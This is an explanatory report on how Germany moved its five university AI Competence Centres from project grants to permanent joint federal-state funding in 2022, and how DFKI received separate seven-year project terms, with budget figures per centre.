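# Permanent federal and state funding for Germany's AI Competence Centres since 2022

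## From project grants to the 2020 AI Strategy update

Germany's AI Competence Centres (*KI-Kompetenzzentren*), called "centres of excellence for AI research" in English government texts, are six research centres that the federal government supports under its national AI strategy. Five belong to universities, and the sixth is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit public-private partnership. The five university centres ran on fixed-term grants until mid-2022. On 1 July 2022, as TU Dresden announced in *Eins von fünf* (2022), they moved to permanent funding from the federal research ministry (the BMBF until 2025, the BMFTR since then) and their host states. DFKI received separate terms.

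### The six centres

BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, is part of the Technical University of Berlin and works on large-scale data management, machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and the overlap between them. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) is a joint venture of the city's two large universities, LMU and TUM. In Tübingen, the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems run the Tübingen AI Center, which aims to develop learning systems that need less data and cope with unexpected conditions. ScaDS.AI links TU Dresden and Leipzig University and specialises in AI that depends on very large or messy data sets. The Lamarr Institute brings together TU Dortmund, the University of Bonn and two Fraunhofer institutes, in Dortmund and Sankt Augustin. Until 2022 it was called ML2R (Competence Center Machine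 Learning Rhine-Ruhr).

DFKI, which dates from 1988 and has a presence in seven states, is older and far larger than the other centres. *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, an overview from July 2022, put its staff at about 1,480 and its financial volume for 2021 at 76.3 million euros. BIFOLD had a little over 70 researchers at that time.

### Why permanent federal money for a university was hard to arrange

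The German constitution, the Basic Law, leaves public tasks to the states (*Länder*) unless it provides otherwise, and universities are mostly a state task. Under Article 104a, the federal government and the states each pay for their own tasks. *Grundgesetzliche Kompetenzverteilung zwischen Bund und Ländern in den Bereichen Bildung und Wissenschaft* (2014), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, traces the arrangement to 1949, when control over education and culture was to be the core of the states' restored autonomy after the centralised education system of the Nazi years.

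Article 91b is the exception, and since 1969 it has let the federal government and the states fund research together when the matter has importance beyond one region. For a long time, though, the exception was narrower for universities than for other research bodies. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste in June 2014, the two levels of government could jointly support whole institutions outside universities, such as those of the Max Planck Society, but within universities they could support only projects limited in topic and duration.

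Parliament removed that restriction with the amending law of 23 December 2014, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 91b)* (2014). The new wording, reproduced in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Zusammenarbeit von Bund und Ländern im Hochschulbereich*, took effect on 1 January 2015. It lets the federal and state governments cooperate in supporting "science, research and teaching" in general, provided the matter has more than regional importance. However, an agreement that mainly concerns universities needs the consent of all sixteen states, including those that neither pay for it nor gain from it. In *Großer Erfolg für die deutsche Wissenschaft*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) welcomed the federal government's new ability to support individual universities and institutes permanently.

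Project funding pays for a defined piece of work and stops on a set date, while institutional funding supports the organisation itself and continues from year to year. A four-year project grant works well enough for doctoral students, postdocs and computers, but a German professorship is normally a post for life. A university that opens one with a four-year grant must find the salary itself from the fifth year on, and the search for a candidate uses up part of the four years. A strong candidate with an offer from abroad can also see that the grant will run out. The federal ministry cannot solve this by decree, because the universities and their states are responsible for creating and filling professorships.

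### Two rounds of competition, 2013 and 2017

All five university centres grew out of two federal calls for proposals, according to DLR Projektträger, an agency that manages research grants for the ministry. The call of 20 February 2013 concerned "big data", data sets too large or too varied for ordinary tools. In March 2014 the research minister, Johanna Wanka, announced the two winners of the national competition at the CeBIT computer fair, as TU Dresden reported in *Nationale Kompetenzzentren für Big Data auf der CeBIT angekündigt* (2014). They were the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) and ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig, the forerunner of ScaDS.AI.

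The initial funding was modest. *Gathering expertise to fight data overload* (2014) puts it at roughly 10 million euros for the two centres together, and TU Dresden's *Startschuss für das Big-Data-Kompetenzzentrum „ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig“* (2014) gives more than 5 million for the Saxon centre's first four years. ScaDS opened on 13 October 2014, eleven weeks before the new Article 91b took effect, so joint institutional funding for a university centre was not yet available. After the four years, the ministry extended the project for another three, according to *Big Data Competence Center ScaDS Dresden / Leipzig (2014-2018)*.

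The second call, of 17 May 2017, was for machine learning and produced four centres, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and the Rhine-Ruhr region. The Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML) received about 8.5 million euros over four years, backdated to 1 August 2018 (TU Berlin, 2018). By then the constitution no longer prevented longer-term funding, but the ministry again chose project grants. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Maschinelles Lernen in die Fläche bringen* (2018), the launch announcement for ML2R, describes a centre set up for four years "at first" and already seeking long-term continuation.

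### The AI Strategy and the plan to double the grants

The federal cabinet adopted its Artificial Intelligence Strategy on 15 November 2018. Both rounds of grants were already running, so for the university centres the strategy did not mean a new foundation. It gave existing projects a common label and a place in a national plan, along with the prospect of more money. (The Joint Science Conference later dated the centres' federal project funding from 2019, which fits the strategy's accounting period better than it fits the centres' history.)

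The federal government planned to spend about 3 billion euros on the strategy by 2025. In January 2020, in reply to written questions from members of the liberal FDP, it said that the 2020 budget had added some 508 million euros in spending and spending commitments (Bundesregierung, *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2020). It also said it could reach the 3 billion total partly by counting research money meant for a wider goal, raising German research spending to 3.5 per cent of economic output.

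The first concrete step for the centres came in November 2019, when the federal government undertook to double their funding by 2022 in *Zwischenbericht ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, its interim report on the strategy's first year. The centres had submitted expansion plans, and a scientific advisory board with international members had reviewed them favourably. The ministry was also talking to the host states about more teaching capacity. It needed the states' cooperation because the strategy aimed to create 100 new AI professorships nationwide, some of them at the centres, and only the universities and states could create the posts.

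The Bundesregierung's answer of January 2020 also gives the federal grants centre by centre.

| Centre | Project it grew out of | Year of the federal call | Federal project money |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIFOLD | BBDC and BZML | 2013 and 2017 | about 16 million euros, 2019–2022 |
| Lamarr Institute | ML2R | 2017 | about 16 million euros, 2019–2022 |
| MCML | Munich machine-learning centre | 2017 | about 14 million euros, 2019–2022 |
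| Tübingen AI Center | Tübingen machine-learning centre | 2017 | about 13 million euros, 2019–2022 |
| ScaDS.AI | ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig | 2013 | about 11 million euros, 2019–2022 |
| DFKI | – | – | up to 5.5 million euros a year |

The five university sums come to about 70 million euros, or some 3.5 million a year per centre. They probably leave out most of the promised increase. Five days after that answer, the ministry, the Berlin government and the university issued a joint press release, TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020). *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* states that the ministry had originally set aside 64 million euros for the centres for 2019 to 2022 and had since doubled the amount. It also puts BIFOLD's share at over 32 million, twice the figure in the table, after an addition of 18 million. The numbers do not match exactly (32 less 18 is 14, not 16), but they put funding for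 the centres at around 16 million euros a year before the increase and around 32 million after it.

The merger of BBDC and BZML into BIFOLD prompted the press release. DLR Projektträger dates the merger to 2019, though in January 2020 the government still described it as planned for that year. The federal money went to the institute, while the state of Berlin pledged to create eight new AI professorships at the Technical University and the Free University. The state's budget at the time already included 3.5 million euros for these posts, which would outlast the federal grant due to end in 2022.

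### From three billion to five

In June 2020 the governing coalition agreed on a stimulus programme to counter the economic effects of the pandemic. Its "Future Package" raised planned federal spending on AI from 3 billion to 5 billion euros by 2025. The German Federal Government (2020), in the English text of its strategy update, lists the intended uses: new supercomputers, access to data previously unavailable to researchers, AI "ecosystems" with international appeal, lasting support for the centres, and closer ties between the centres and regional companies.

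The extra 2 billion euros made expansion easier to pay for, but could not provide permanent funding because it was a planning total with a final year. In December 2020 the government was still drafting the scheme for dividing up the money, and it ruled that any spending beyond the total would have to be fully and permanently covered from elsewhere. A centre with tenured staff would still need money in 2026 and beyond, which called for an agreement with the states under Article 91b.

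### The December 2020 update

On 13 November 2020 the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where the federal and state governments decide on research they fund together, adopted an administrative agreement on joint, permanent and institutional funding for five university-based AI centres, according to the GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020). Agreements centred on universities require a unanimous vote, so the eleven states without a centre also consented. At the same meeting the GWK approved a second programme, worth up to about 133 million euros over four years, for AI in university teaching. Universities could apply singly or in groups, and the federal government was to pay 90 per cent. This programme gave states without a centre something to gain from the meeting, though the GWK does not present it as offered in exchange for their consent.

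The cabinet adopted the update of the AI Strategy on 2 December, nineteen days later. The update commits the federal government and the states to funding the five university centres permanently, "subject to an excellent scientific evaluation". The German text uses the verb *verstetigen*, to put on a continuing footing. This commitment confirmed, in less detail, what the federal and state ministers had already settled in the GWK agreement. That agreement also made the funding conditional on a successful scientific review and, unlike the update, gave a planned starting date of 1 January 2022.

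The update names DFKI alongside the five university centres as part of the national network, but two sentences later it promises permanent funding only for "the five university centres". DFKI was left out deliberately. The November agreement was for alliances of university departments led by a university, and DFKI is not such an alliance. The GWK had also announced that work on DFKI's future would proceed in parallel.

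The network was to have "at least twelve centres and hubs". When FDP members asked about at least twelve competence centres, the Bundesregierung replied that the national centres were already complete, and listed the six. The rest would be application hubs, which connect research with companies in a region or an industry. One such hub, for logistics, existed in Dortmund in January 2020, and the government planned others for that year. The update kept to this count, so the target of twelve did not include six more research centres with a claim to permanent funding.

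Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, responded on the day the cabinet met. Its president, Achim Berg, welcomed the update as a signal but found no clear priorities in it. He said its many projects lacked the targets needed to measure the strategy's success later and correct its course, and Bitkom (2020) called for another update in the next parliamentary term. The FDP had already asked for performance indicators and a timetable, and the Bundesregierung had referred it to an interim report and a coming review without naming any indicators. The update does describe some that the government was collecting, including the number of German AI publications and the share of companies using AI, but it sets no targets for them. Berg's criticism is only partly fair to the plans for the centres, since the government had named five recipients and tied their funding to a review. But the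 update does not define an "excellent" result, and its passage on the network gives no date by which the twelve centres and hubs should exist.

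## How the joint funding of the five university centres works

The GWK adopted the agreement that sets the terms of the funding in November 2020. Only five of the sixteen states contribute, each to the centre on its own territory: Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony. The federal government and these states signed the agreement at the end of 2020, according to a federal background note in *Kick Off für Sächsisches KI-Kompetenzzentrum ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig* (2022), a press release from Saxony's science ministry.

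### Who may form a centre

The GWK defined an AI Competence Centre as an alliance of parts of one or more universities, with one university required to coordinate it. Research institutes outside the universities may join but may not lead. Because a centre includes only parts of universities, the federal government can give continuing support to a group of professors and laboratories without becoming a co-funder of the whole university.

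The outside institutes still have a good deal of influence under the rule on coordination. One of the two directors at Tübingen, Bernhard Schölkopf, comes from the Max Planck Institute, and ten outside research institutes belong to ScaDS.AI, according to *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*. TU Dortmund's *AI Competence Center Receives Permanent Funding* shows that two of Lamarr's four directors in 2022 represented Fraunhofer institutes. BIFOLD started from a single university, but *Millionenförderung für KI-Forschung „made in Berlin“* (2022), a joint press release by TU Berlin and the Berlin government, announced a coming agreement with the Charité, the city's university hospital, that would make BIFOLD an institute of both.

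The agreement covered only the five centres that already held federal project grants, with no open competition for the permanent funding. A centre could fail the scientific review on which its funding depended, but the reviewers could not replace it with a stronger group from elsewhere.

### Half each, under two ceilings

The federal ministry and the host state pay equal amounts for each centre. The ministry spends at most 50 million euros a year on the five centres together, and each centre has its own yearly federal maximum of between 7.5 and 12.5 million. The states' matching money doubles these limits to 100 million euros a year for the whole scheme and between 15 and 25 million for a single centre.

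Funding all five centres at the top federal rate would cost the ministry 62.5 million euros, which exceeds its limit of 50 million. An equal division would give each centre 10 million. Once the full 50 million is in use, anything one centre gets above 10 million has to come out of the others' shares.

BIFOLD, for example, receives 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from Berlin. The federal share is 1.5 million below the maximum the agreement allows. BIFOLD's earlier federal project funding averaged about 8 million a year, so the federal contribution rose by only about 3 million, and most of the growth came from Berlin.

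The new ceiling raised federal funding for the five centres from around 32 million euros a year to 50 million. The states, which had contributed much less, took on up to another 50 million. Saxony had started paying before it had to. According to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service, the cabinet in Dresden agreed to contribute 1.85 million euros to ScaDS in 2020 and 3.7 million a year from 2021. It expected this to improve the centre's chances of permanent federal support. Under the 50:50 rule, Saxony's share is now almost 10 million, more than two and a half times the earlier commitment.

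Half is a large share for a host state to pay. *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2023 und 2024*, a table from the national higher education research institute DZHW, lists the planned contributions to Germany's main joint research programmes. In 2024 the federal government was to pay about 90 per cent of the public funding for the Helmholtz Association, which runs large research centres, and 75 per cent of the funding for the Excellence Strategy, which supports top university research. Equal splits are less common, though the programme for long-term projects at the academies of sciences has one.

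The equal split benefits the centres by giving both governments a serious stake in them, but it also makes them dependent on two budgets. The GWK described the state's contribution as one "of corresponding amount" to the federal one, but did not explain what happens to the federal half if a host state pays less than it promised. Under a strict reading of the 50:50 rule, a centre would lose two million euros if its state cut one million.

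### The 2021 review and the late start

The planned start on 1 January 2022 left about thirteen months for the review, the decision on amounts and the practical arrangements. In early 2021, the government of North Rhine-Westphalia told members of the state parliament that the federal government had begun talks on implementing the agreement (Landesregierung NRW, 2021). The state government could not yet give them firm plans for new professorships, and noted that universities choose the fields of their professorships themselves.

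An international panel of experts evaluated the five centres during 2021, and all five passed. The federal and state governments had created a joint committee of their representatives to accompany the centres' setup and development and to set the conditions for their funding. On 17 December 2021, this committee used the evaluation results to decide how much permanent funding each centre would receive. Each centre's combined federal and state funding is between 19.2 and 22 million euros a year, and these amounts have applied in full since 2023.

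The agreement allowed the committee to set the federal maximum anywhere from 7.5 to 12.5 million euros per centre, but the actual federal shares range only from 9.6 to 11 million. The five centres thus received nearly equal treatment, with slightly more for BIFOLD. The universities and ministries announced that the review was successful but gave no scores or criteria, so it is unclear whether BIFOLD received more because of a better assessment, its origin in two earlier centres, or a larger plan. The similar amounts suggest that the review served more to decide whether centres qualified for funding than to rank them.

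The permanent funding began on 1 July 2022, six months later than planned. None of the announcements from that summer gives a reason, but the late decision on the amounts may have contributed. The committee settled them only fifteen days before the planned start, with Christmas in between. Until then, neither the ministries nor the universities knew what sum to put in a budget or in a contract with a new professor. This made a January start unrealistic, but it does not by itself explain the delay until July.

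The delay probably did the centres little harm, though they lost half a year of funding at the higher rate. TU Berlin describes a direct transfer from project grants to institutional funding on 1 July, which implies that the ministry kept paying the old grants until then.

### What each centre receives

The amounts come from separate announcements, which differ in precision. TUM's *Big coup for AI research in Munich* (2022) gives an exact sum for MCML. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), from Baden-Württemberg's science ministry (MWK Baden-Württemberg), puts the Tübingen centre's funding at just under 20 million euros a year. For ScaDS.AI, Saxony's ministry gave a figure of almost 20 million, and TU Dresden's *Kontinuität für KI-Spitzenforschung in Sachsen* (2022) gives around 20 million. Lamarr's funders instead announced a total for several years. Transport Journal (2022) reported this total,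 at the institute's inauguration in September 2022, as around 126 million euros from the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia, "initially until 2028".

| Centre | Host state | Total per year | Paid by each side | Announced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIFOLD | Berlin | 22 million euros | 11 million | TU Berlin |
| MCML | Bavaria | 19.6 million euros | 9.8 million | TUM |
| Tübingen AI Center | Baden-Württemberg | just under 20 million euros | just under 10 million | MWK Baden-Württemberg |
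| ScaDS.AI | Saxony | almost 20 million euros | almost 10 million | SMWK |
| Lamarr Institute | North Rhine-Westphalia | about 19.4 million euros (calculated) | about 9.7 million | Transport Journal |

The yearly figure for Lamarr assumes that its 126 million euros is spread evenly over six and a half years, from 1 July 2022 to the end of 2028. The other amounts support this. BIFOLD and MCML together receive 41.6 million of the 100 million available a year, which leaves 58.4 million for Lamarr and the two remaining centres. Those two receive at least 19.2 million each, so Lamarr can receive at most 20 million. Spreading its total over six years would give 21 million a year, and over five and a half years nearly 23 million. Both are too high, so "until 2028" almost certainly means until the end of that year.

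Even if Tübingen, ScaDS.AI and Lamarr all received the minimum, the five centres would use 99.2 million euros of the 100 million euro ceiling. The governments therefore have almost no room to increase one centre's funding or admit a sixth university centre unless they cut another centre's funding or raise the ceiling.

### Yearly budgets behind a permanent promise

Parliaments decide on public spending through their budgets, so an agreement between governments does not itself release any money. For example, the GWK's *Innovation in der Hochschullehre* (2026), the current version of an agreement to strengthen university teaching "permanently", is explicitly conditional on the federal and state legislatures providing the funds. Each AI centre likewise depends on the federal parliament and that of its host state, which makes six parliaments in total for the five centres.

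BMBF's *Entwurf zum Bundeshaushaltsplan 2025* (2024), the ministry's section of the draft federal budget for 2025, lists the centres in a named spending group together with new large research centres in two eastern German coal-mining regions. This makes their funding harder to cut unnoticed than if it were part of a general AI programme. The ministry's total planned spending was 22.3 billion euros, so the maximum of 50 million for the five centres would be about 0.2 per cent of it.

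The funding could still be cut even though it is a small share of the budget. The same draft contains a negative entry of 813.5 million euros for the ministry as a whole, which normally means savings that the ministry still has to find during the year, and it can look for them in many programmes. The ministry can also make binding promises for later years, within limits that parliament sets in the budget. Under the 2025 draft, it could have committed up to 1.79 billion euros for 2028, 1.16 billion for 2029 and 229 million for 2030. These limits apply to all its programmes together, but they show how quickly firm commitments shrink, even in a ministry that funds many permanent institutions.

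The DZHW table of joint research funding, which covers almost 18 billion euros for 2024, has no line for the centres. According to a note, the table leaves out some further agreements between the federal government and individual states, which probably include those for the centres. The fixed-term programme for AI in university teaching does have its own line, with 35 million euros for 2024. Tracing the centres' public funding therefore requires combining figures from the federal budget and five state budgets.

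The funding has continued since the coalition that made it permanent broke up in late 2024. When Cem Özdemir later visited as federal research minister, the Tübingen AI Center still described itself as permanently funded by the federal and state governments. *Network of German Centres of Excellence for AI Research* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies last updated in December 2025, lists all six centres as receiving money from the federal research ministry.

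### The 2028 horizon

In one press release, Saxony's ministry called the funding for ScaDS.AI permanent but said that almost 20 million euros a year would be paid "until 2028". TU Dresden's report on the same opening event gave no end date. Lamarr's total is also given as running until 2028, but only "initially". The state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, spoke at a ceremony for the Tübingen centre in July 2023. According to an English account in India Education Diary, *University Of Tübingen Establishes National AI Center With A Symposium* (2023), he referred to "ten million euros each year until 2028". The same account puts the total at 20 million a year, so the ten million must be each government's share.

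Three state governments named the same year for three different centres, so the date probably comes from the joint funding decision. It would then also apply to BIFOLD and MCML, although TU Berlin and TUM mentioned only yearly sums. *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick* also suggests that the funding has a time limit, since in July 2022 it described the professorships planned at ScaDS.AI as appointments for the "new funding period".

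Most likely, the centres have no closing date and only the amounts that the committee set in December 2021 expire at the end of 2028. The federal government and each host state would then have to agree on the sums for 2029 and after. The word "initially" fits this reading better than it fits a plan to end the funding. The joint committee would be the natural body to decide, since it set the first amounts and is responsible for the centres' further development. None of the announcements that mention 2028 gives a date for that decision or says whether a second scientific review will come first. The GWK's account of the agreement mentions a review only as a condition of entry and gives no rules for changing or ending the funding.

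Permanent joint funding can still be ended, as the agreement on the academies' programme shows. The agreement, in a document of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, has no end date, but after an initial four years it can be terminated at the end of any calendar year with two years' notice. A scientific commission also uses independent evaluation to check regularly whether the programme's projects still qualify. These terms do not bind the AI centres, but they are a reasonable guide to what German governments mean by funding research without an end date, which is that support continues until someone decides to stop it and recipients get some warning.

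Even that weaker kind of permanence gives the centres much more security than a fixed term would. The GWK's programme for AI in university teaching had an expiry clause, so nobody had to decide to close it. When asked about a successor, the federal government replied that the programme would end in 2025 as agreed and that the projects were now a task for the states and universities. To end support for a centre, a government would have to withdraw from a commitment it had publicly called permanent, or refuse to agree on new amounts for 2029.

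## How DFKI was included on different terms

The 2020 agreement covers only university-led alliances. DFKI is a GmbH, a German limited liability company, and has industrial firms among its shareholders. To support it alongside the university centres, the federal and state governments had to negotiate separate terms.

### A company with sites in seven states

DFKI began in Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland and later opened sites in Bremen, Lower Saxony, Berlin, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. Each university centre has a single host state that pays half, but DFKI's state half had to come from seven governments, none with an obvious reason to pay for laboratories in another state.

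DFKI's private shareholders were a further complication. DFKI (2025) reported that its supervisory board elected Oscar-Werner Reif, who represents the life-science company Sartorius as a shareholder, as its chair in November 2025. He succeeded Ferri Abolhassan of Deutsche Telekom, and an official from Rhineland-Palatinate's science ministry became deputy chair. Sartorius has also had an AI laboratory at DFKI's Kaiserslautern site since 2019 and uses the results in its own products. Permanent public funding for all of DFKI would therefore partly benefit its private owners, which is a reasonable argument for funding it by project and asking the owners to contribute.

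DFKI is also funded differently from a university institute. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), DFKI's entry in the federal parliament's register of lobbyists, states that the company has no institutional basic funding and depends on winning projects. It had about 400 projects running at the end of 2022. DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its annual accounts, reports total output of 93.8 million euros for 2025, down from 96.2 million the year before. Staff costs were 72.1 million. The company ended the year with 6.4 million in cash, enough for about one month of salaries, so it needs a steady supply of new grants and orders.

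The federal government and the states chose to fund DFKI through project grants for a fixed period. The constitution did not prevent them from trying to agree on permanent institutional funding for DFKI too, since the old limits of Article 91b applied only to universities.

### The declaration of October 2021

In October 2021 the federal research ministry and the seven states signed a joint declaration of intent. DFKI announced that they would support it with an additional 22 million euros a year, half of it from the federal government. The research minister, Anja Karliczek, said the agreement put DFKI on a "solid, sustainable footing". She added that it was now the private shareholders' turn to increase their contribution too.

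Berlin is the only state in both this group and the group of five that fund university centres. Together, the two arrangements involve eleven of the sixteen states.

The 22 million was probably not all new money. The federal government had already set aside up to 5.5 million euros a year for DFKI before the declaration, and at least some of the states were paying too. When DFKI announced the final terms in December 2022, it wrote of "up to" 22 million and dropped the word "additional". The new sum most likely included the older federal support, in which case the federal maximum doubled from 5.5 to 11 million.

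### How the states divide their half

The governments published no formula for dividing the states' 11 million euros. The best evidence comes from *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz des Landes Bremen* (Senat Bremen, 2024), the state government's answers to questions from the conservative CDU. Bremen paid DFKI 1.6 million euros in 2020, 2.6 million in 2021 and 2.9 million in 2022. After about 2.5 million in 2023, it planned a flat 2.375 million a year from 2024 to 2027. The federal research ministry adds "corridor funds" (*Korridormittel*) of about the same amount, and DFKI's Bremen site wins the rest of its money in open competition.

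This suggests that the 50:50 rule applies to each site separately, with the federal government roughly matching what each state pays for research within that state. The grants in the register are consistent with this, since each state's entry lists only sites in that state. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) gives the figures for 2023, and the 2026 entry gives those for 2025.

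| State | Sites | Grants in 2023 | Grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Saxony | Oldenburg, Osnabrück | 4.04 million euros | 5.43 million euros |
| Saarland | Saarbrücken | 1.17 million euros | 3.23 million euros |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | Kaiserslautern | 1.40 million euros | 3.08 million euros |
| Bremen | Bremen | 2.31 million euros | 2.44 million euros |
| Hesse | Darmstadt | 1.09 million euros | 1.90 million euros |
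| Schleswig-Holstein | Lübeck | 1.00 million euros | 1.70 million euros |
| Berlin | Berlin | no entry | no entry |
| Total | | about 11.0 million euros | about 17.8 million euros |

The table includes all the grants each state made to DFKI, whatever their purpose, so it does not show exactly how the states divided the 11 million. The 2023 total is very close to the promised sum, but that may be a coincidence. By 2025 the six states were paying almost 7 million more than the agreement required of all seven. Lower Saxony paid the most in both years, although DFKI did not start there. Berlin signed the declaration but does not appear in either year. It may pay through another body or have given DFKI little or nothing directly.

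### Did the shareholders pay more?

According to the Bremen government, industrial shareholders, host states and the federal government are each meant to contribute a third of the funding. If the 22 million euros are the two public thirds, the companies would have to contribute about 11 million a year.

Public evidence neither confirms nor rules out that the shareholders' payments reached that amount. Public grants to DFKI in 2025 add up to about 71 million euros. Subtracting these from a total output of 93.8 million leaves a little over 20 million, though the register and the accounts do not measure quite the same thing. Most of the remainder is probably commercial work, which the register ranks as DFKI's second-largest source of income. Neither document separates the shareholders' payments from those of other customers.

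Companies do finance individual projects. DFKI's *KI für die Cloud* (2024) reports that Google paid for four new ones, on subjects including cloud computing. DFKI received only about 350,000 euros in gifts in 2025, nearly all from the chip maker Intel. The accounts also show that the nominal value of the shares DFKI holds in itself fell by 52,000 euros during 2025, so a shareholder probably joined or bought a larger stake. None of this is the kind of general increase Karliczek asked for.

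### Criticism and the 2022 evaluation

When the declaration was made, DFKI had a prominent critic in parliament. In 2021 Thomas Sattelberger, then research spokesman of the liberal FDP, called it a dinosaur, "sluggish and hardly innovative", according to *Ready, Set, Research!* (Schmitz-Kuhl, 2022), an article in the magazine of the engineering association VDE. He objected that DFKI concentrated on developing prototypes and did too little to bring them to market. The charge was serious because DFKI is the only one of the centres whose main purpose is to move research into business.

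DFKI's defence rests on its work with industry. According to Schmitz-Kuhl, it carries out 90 per cent of its projects in close cooperation with industrial partners. That shows companies want to work with DFKI, but it does not answer Sattelberger's point, because a joint project can also end with a prototype that nobody sells. The spin-offs are better evidence: DFKI counted more than 100 by the end of 2022, though it did not say how many survived or how large they became. Its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, conceded that Germany needed to do better at turning research into business, and partly blamed a weak start-up culture.

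Sattelberger gained a say in the matter after the change of government in December 2021, when he became a parliamentary state secretary in the research ministry, responsible for transfer and scientific start-ups. He left at the end of May 2022, shortly after the most visible part of DFKI's evaluation.

The ministry had appointed an international commission to review DFKI's research departments and its results over the previous seven years. DFKI submitted a detailed report, and on 18 May 2022 the commission spent a full day at the Saarbrücken site. More than 100 scientists presented their work and their research plans for the following seven years, demonstrated AI systems and answered questions.

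DFKI published the positive result on 15 December 2022 in *Successful evaluation* (2022). Mario Brandenburg, by then a parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, said the review confirmed DFKI's important role in applied AI research, found great potential for expansion and made 13 specific recommendations. DFKI was to respond with a strategy process over the following months and to step up its research and its transfer of results to industry.

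The announcement gives the number of recommendations but not their content, so outsiders cannot check whether DFKI has carried them out. It is also unclear how far the commission shared Sattelberger's view. The emphasis on more transfer suggests some agreement, but the commission would hardly have cleared the way for seven more years of funding if it had considered DFKI a dinosaur.

### Seven years of project money

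Under the final terms, the federal ministry pays up to 11 million euros a year for seven years, and the host states pay the same amount. DFKI must use the money for specific projects in application-oriented basic research that could have a large effect in practice. Its plans included systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules, which should make their results easier to explain.

The arrangement falls between the two usual kinds of funding. DFKI does not have to win this money in open competition, and it knows years in advance roughly how much to expect. It planned to spend the money on topics beyond its competitively won projects. But it still has to apply for individual grants, and the register lists the research ministry's payments as project funding under the standard conditions for such grants.

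In practice the rules allow some investments that outlast a single research project. The Bremen site used state money and expansion funds to set up or modernise several laboratories, including one for walking robots and one for assisted living, and to create four apprenticeships in mechanics and electronics.

The most obvious difference is that DFKI's funding lasts seven years and stops unless the governments agree to renew it, while the university centres' funding has no end date. Some accounts miss this. Schmitz-Kuhl, for instance, writes that all six centres would become permanent through institutional funding on 1 July 2022, but DFKI was still waiting for the result of its evaluation on that day. The article's figure of 50 million euros a year for the centres is the federal ceiling for the five university centres and does not include DFKI.

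### What 22 million means for DFKI

The maximum for DFKI equals the amount BIFOLD receives, which is the highest among the five university centres. The yearly ceilings for all six centres total 122 million euros.

| | Federal ceiling per year | State ceiling per year | Total | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five university centres | 50 million euros | 50 million euros | 100 million euros | institutional, no closing date |
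| DFKI | 11 million euros | 11 million euros | 22 million euros | projects, seven years |
| All six centres | 61 million euros | 61 million euros | 122 million euros | |

The same sum is much smaller relative to DFKI's size. It equals about 29 per cent of the company's 2021 financial volume of 76.3 million euros, or some 15,000 euros for each of its roughly 1,480 people. Even with the full 22 million euros, DFKI has to find most of its income elsewhere.

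The same pattern appears at DFKI's Bremen site. The state government expects to pay DFKI 19.1 million euros from 2020 to 2027. Matching money from the federal ministry, the EU and others brings the total to 41.5 million. Senat Bremen puts the site's total funding for those years at 135.3 million, including further grants and private contributions that it says the public money makes possible. That is partly fair, since a laboratory with secure funding for equipment and staff can write better applications, but DFKI would surely have won some of the other money anyway.

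### Developments since 2023

The register gives no sign that the governments have changed the terms. In June 2026 DFKI still described itself as a company without institutional basic funding. Its 2025 grants from the research ministry came to 25.5 million euros, well above the 11 million in the agreement. The ministry's total support was down from 28.7 million in 2023, but the figures do not show whether any of the reduction came from the agreed sum.

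DFKI's other public income changed more. Grants from the federal economics ministry fell from 19.0 million euros in 2023 to 9.1 million in 2025. Total public grants fell from about 78.5 million to about 71 million, despite the increase from the states. The agreed 22 million is therefore more important to DFKI than it was at the start. But its real value is shrinking, at least in Bremen, where a flat state contribution until 2027 will pay for fewer researchers as wages rise.

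In June 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026) reported that DFKI would build a Franco-German AI centre by the end of the year with Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. DFKI and Inria had been partners since 2020.

Neither the ministry nor DFKI has published an exact end date for the seven years. If they began at the start of 2023, just after the announcement, they run until the end of 2029. The current funding amounts for the university centres probably expire a year earlier, so the federal government will have to negotiate with both groups of states at nearly the same time.

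## What permanence changed in the centres' planning

According to TU Dortmund, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the research minister in 2022, said the permanent funding would give researchers "planning security" and let them take on longer and more complex questions. Hiring is the best test of that promise because a new professorship commits a university for decades, while a centre can call almost any research programme long-term.

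### Professorships before the money arrived

Schmitz-Kuhl reported in July 2022 that the centres could not advertise their new posts until the institutional funding started. Before the review and the decision on funding amounts in 2021, a university that appointed a professor risked having to pay the salary alone.

A state could remove that risk by paying for posts itself, but according to Schmitz-Kuhl, only Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg had both the money and the political will. By mid-2022 the five university centres had just 15 of the 100 additional AI professorships promised in the national strategy, mostly in Munich and Tübingen. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Ländermaßnahmen*, a list of state measures, lists 134 new AI professorships under Bavaria's own programme, more than the federal target for the whole country. Money was not the only obstacle in other states, since Berlin had already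 budgeted for eight AI professorships in January 2020.

In May 2022 the government announced that the programme of 100 professorships was complete, and most of the posts were at other institutions. According to a subheading in Schmitz-Kuhl's article, only 15 had been "filled", but the text below it shows that the other 85 were not vacant.

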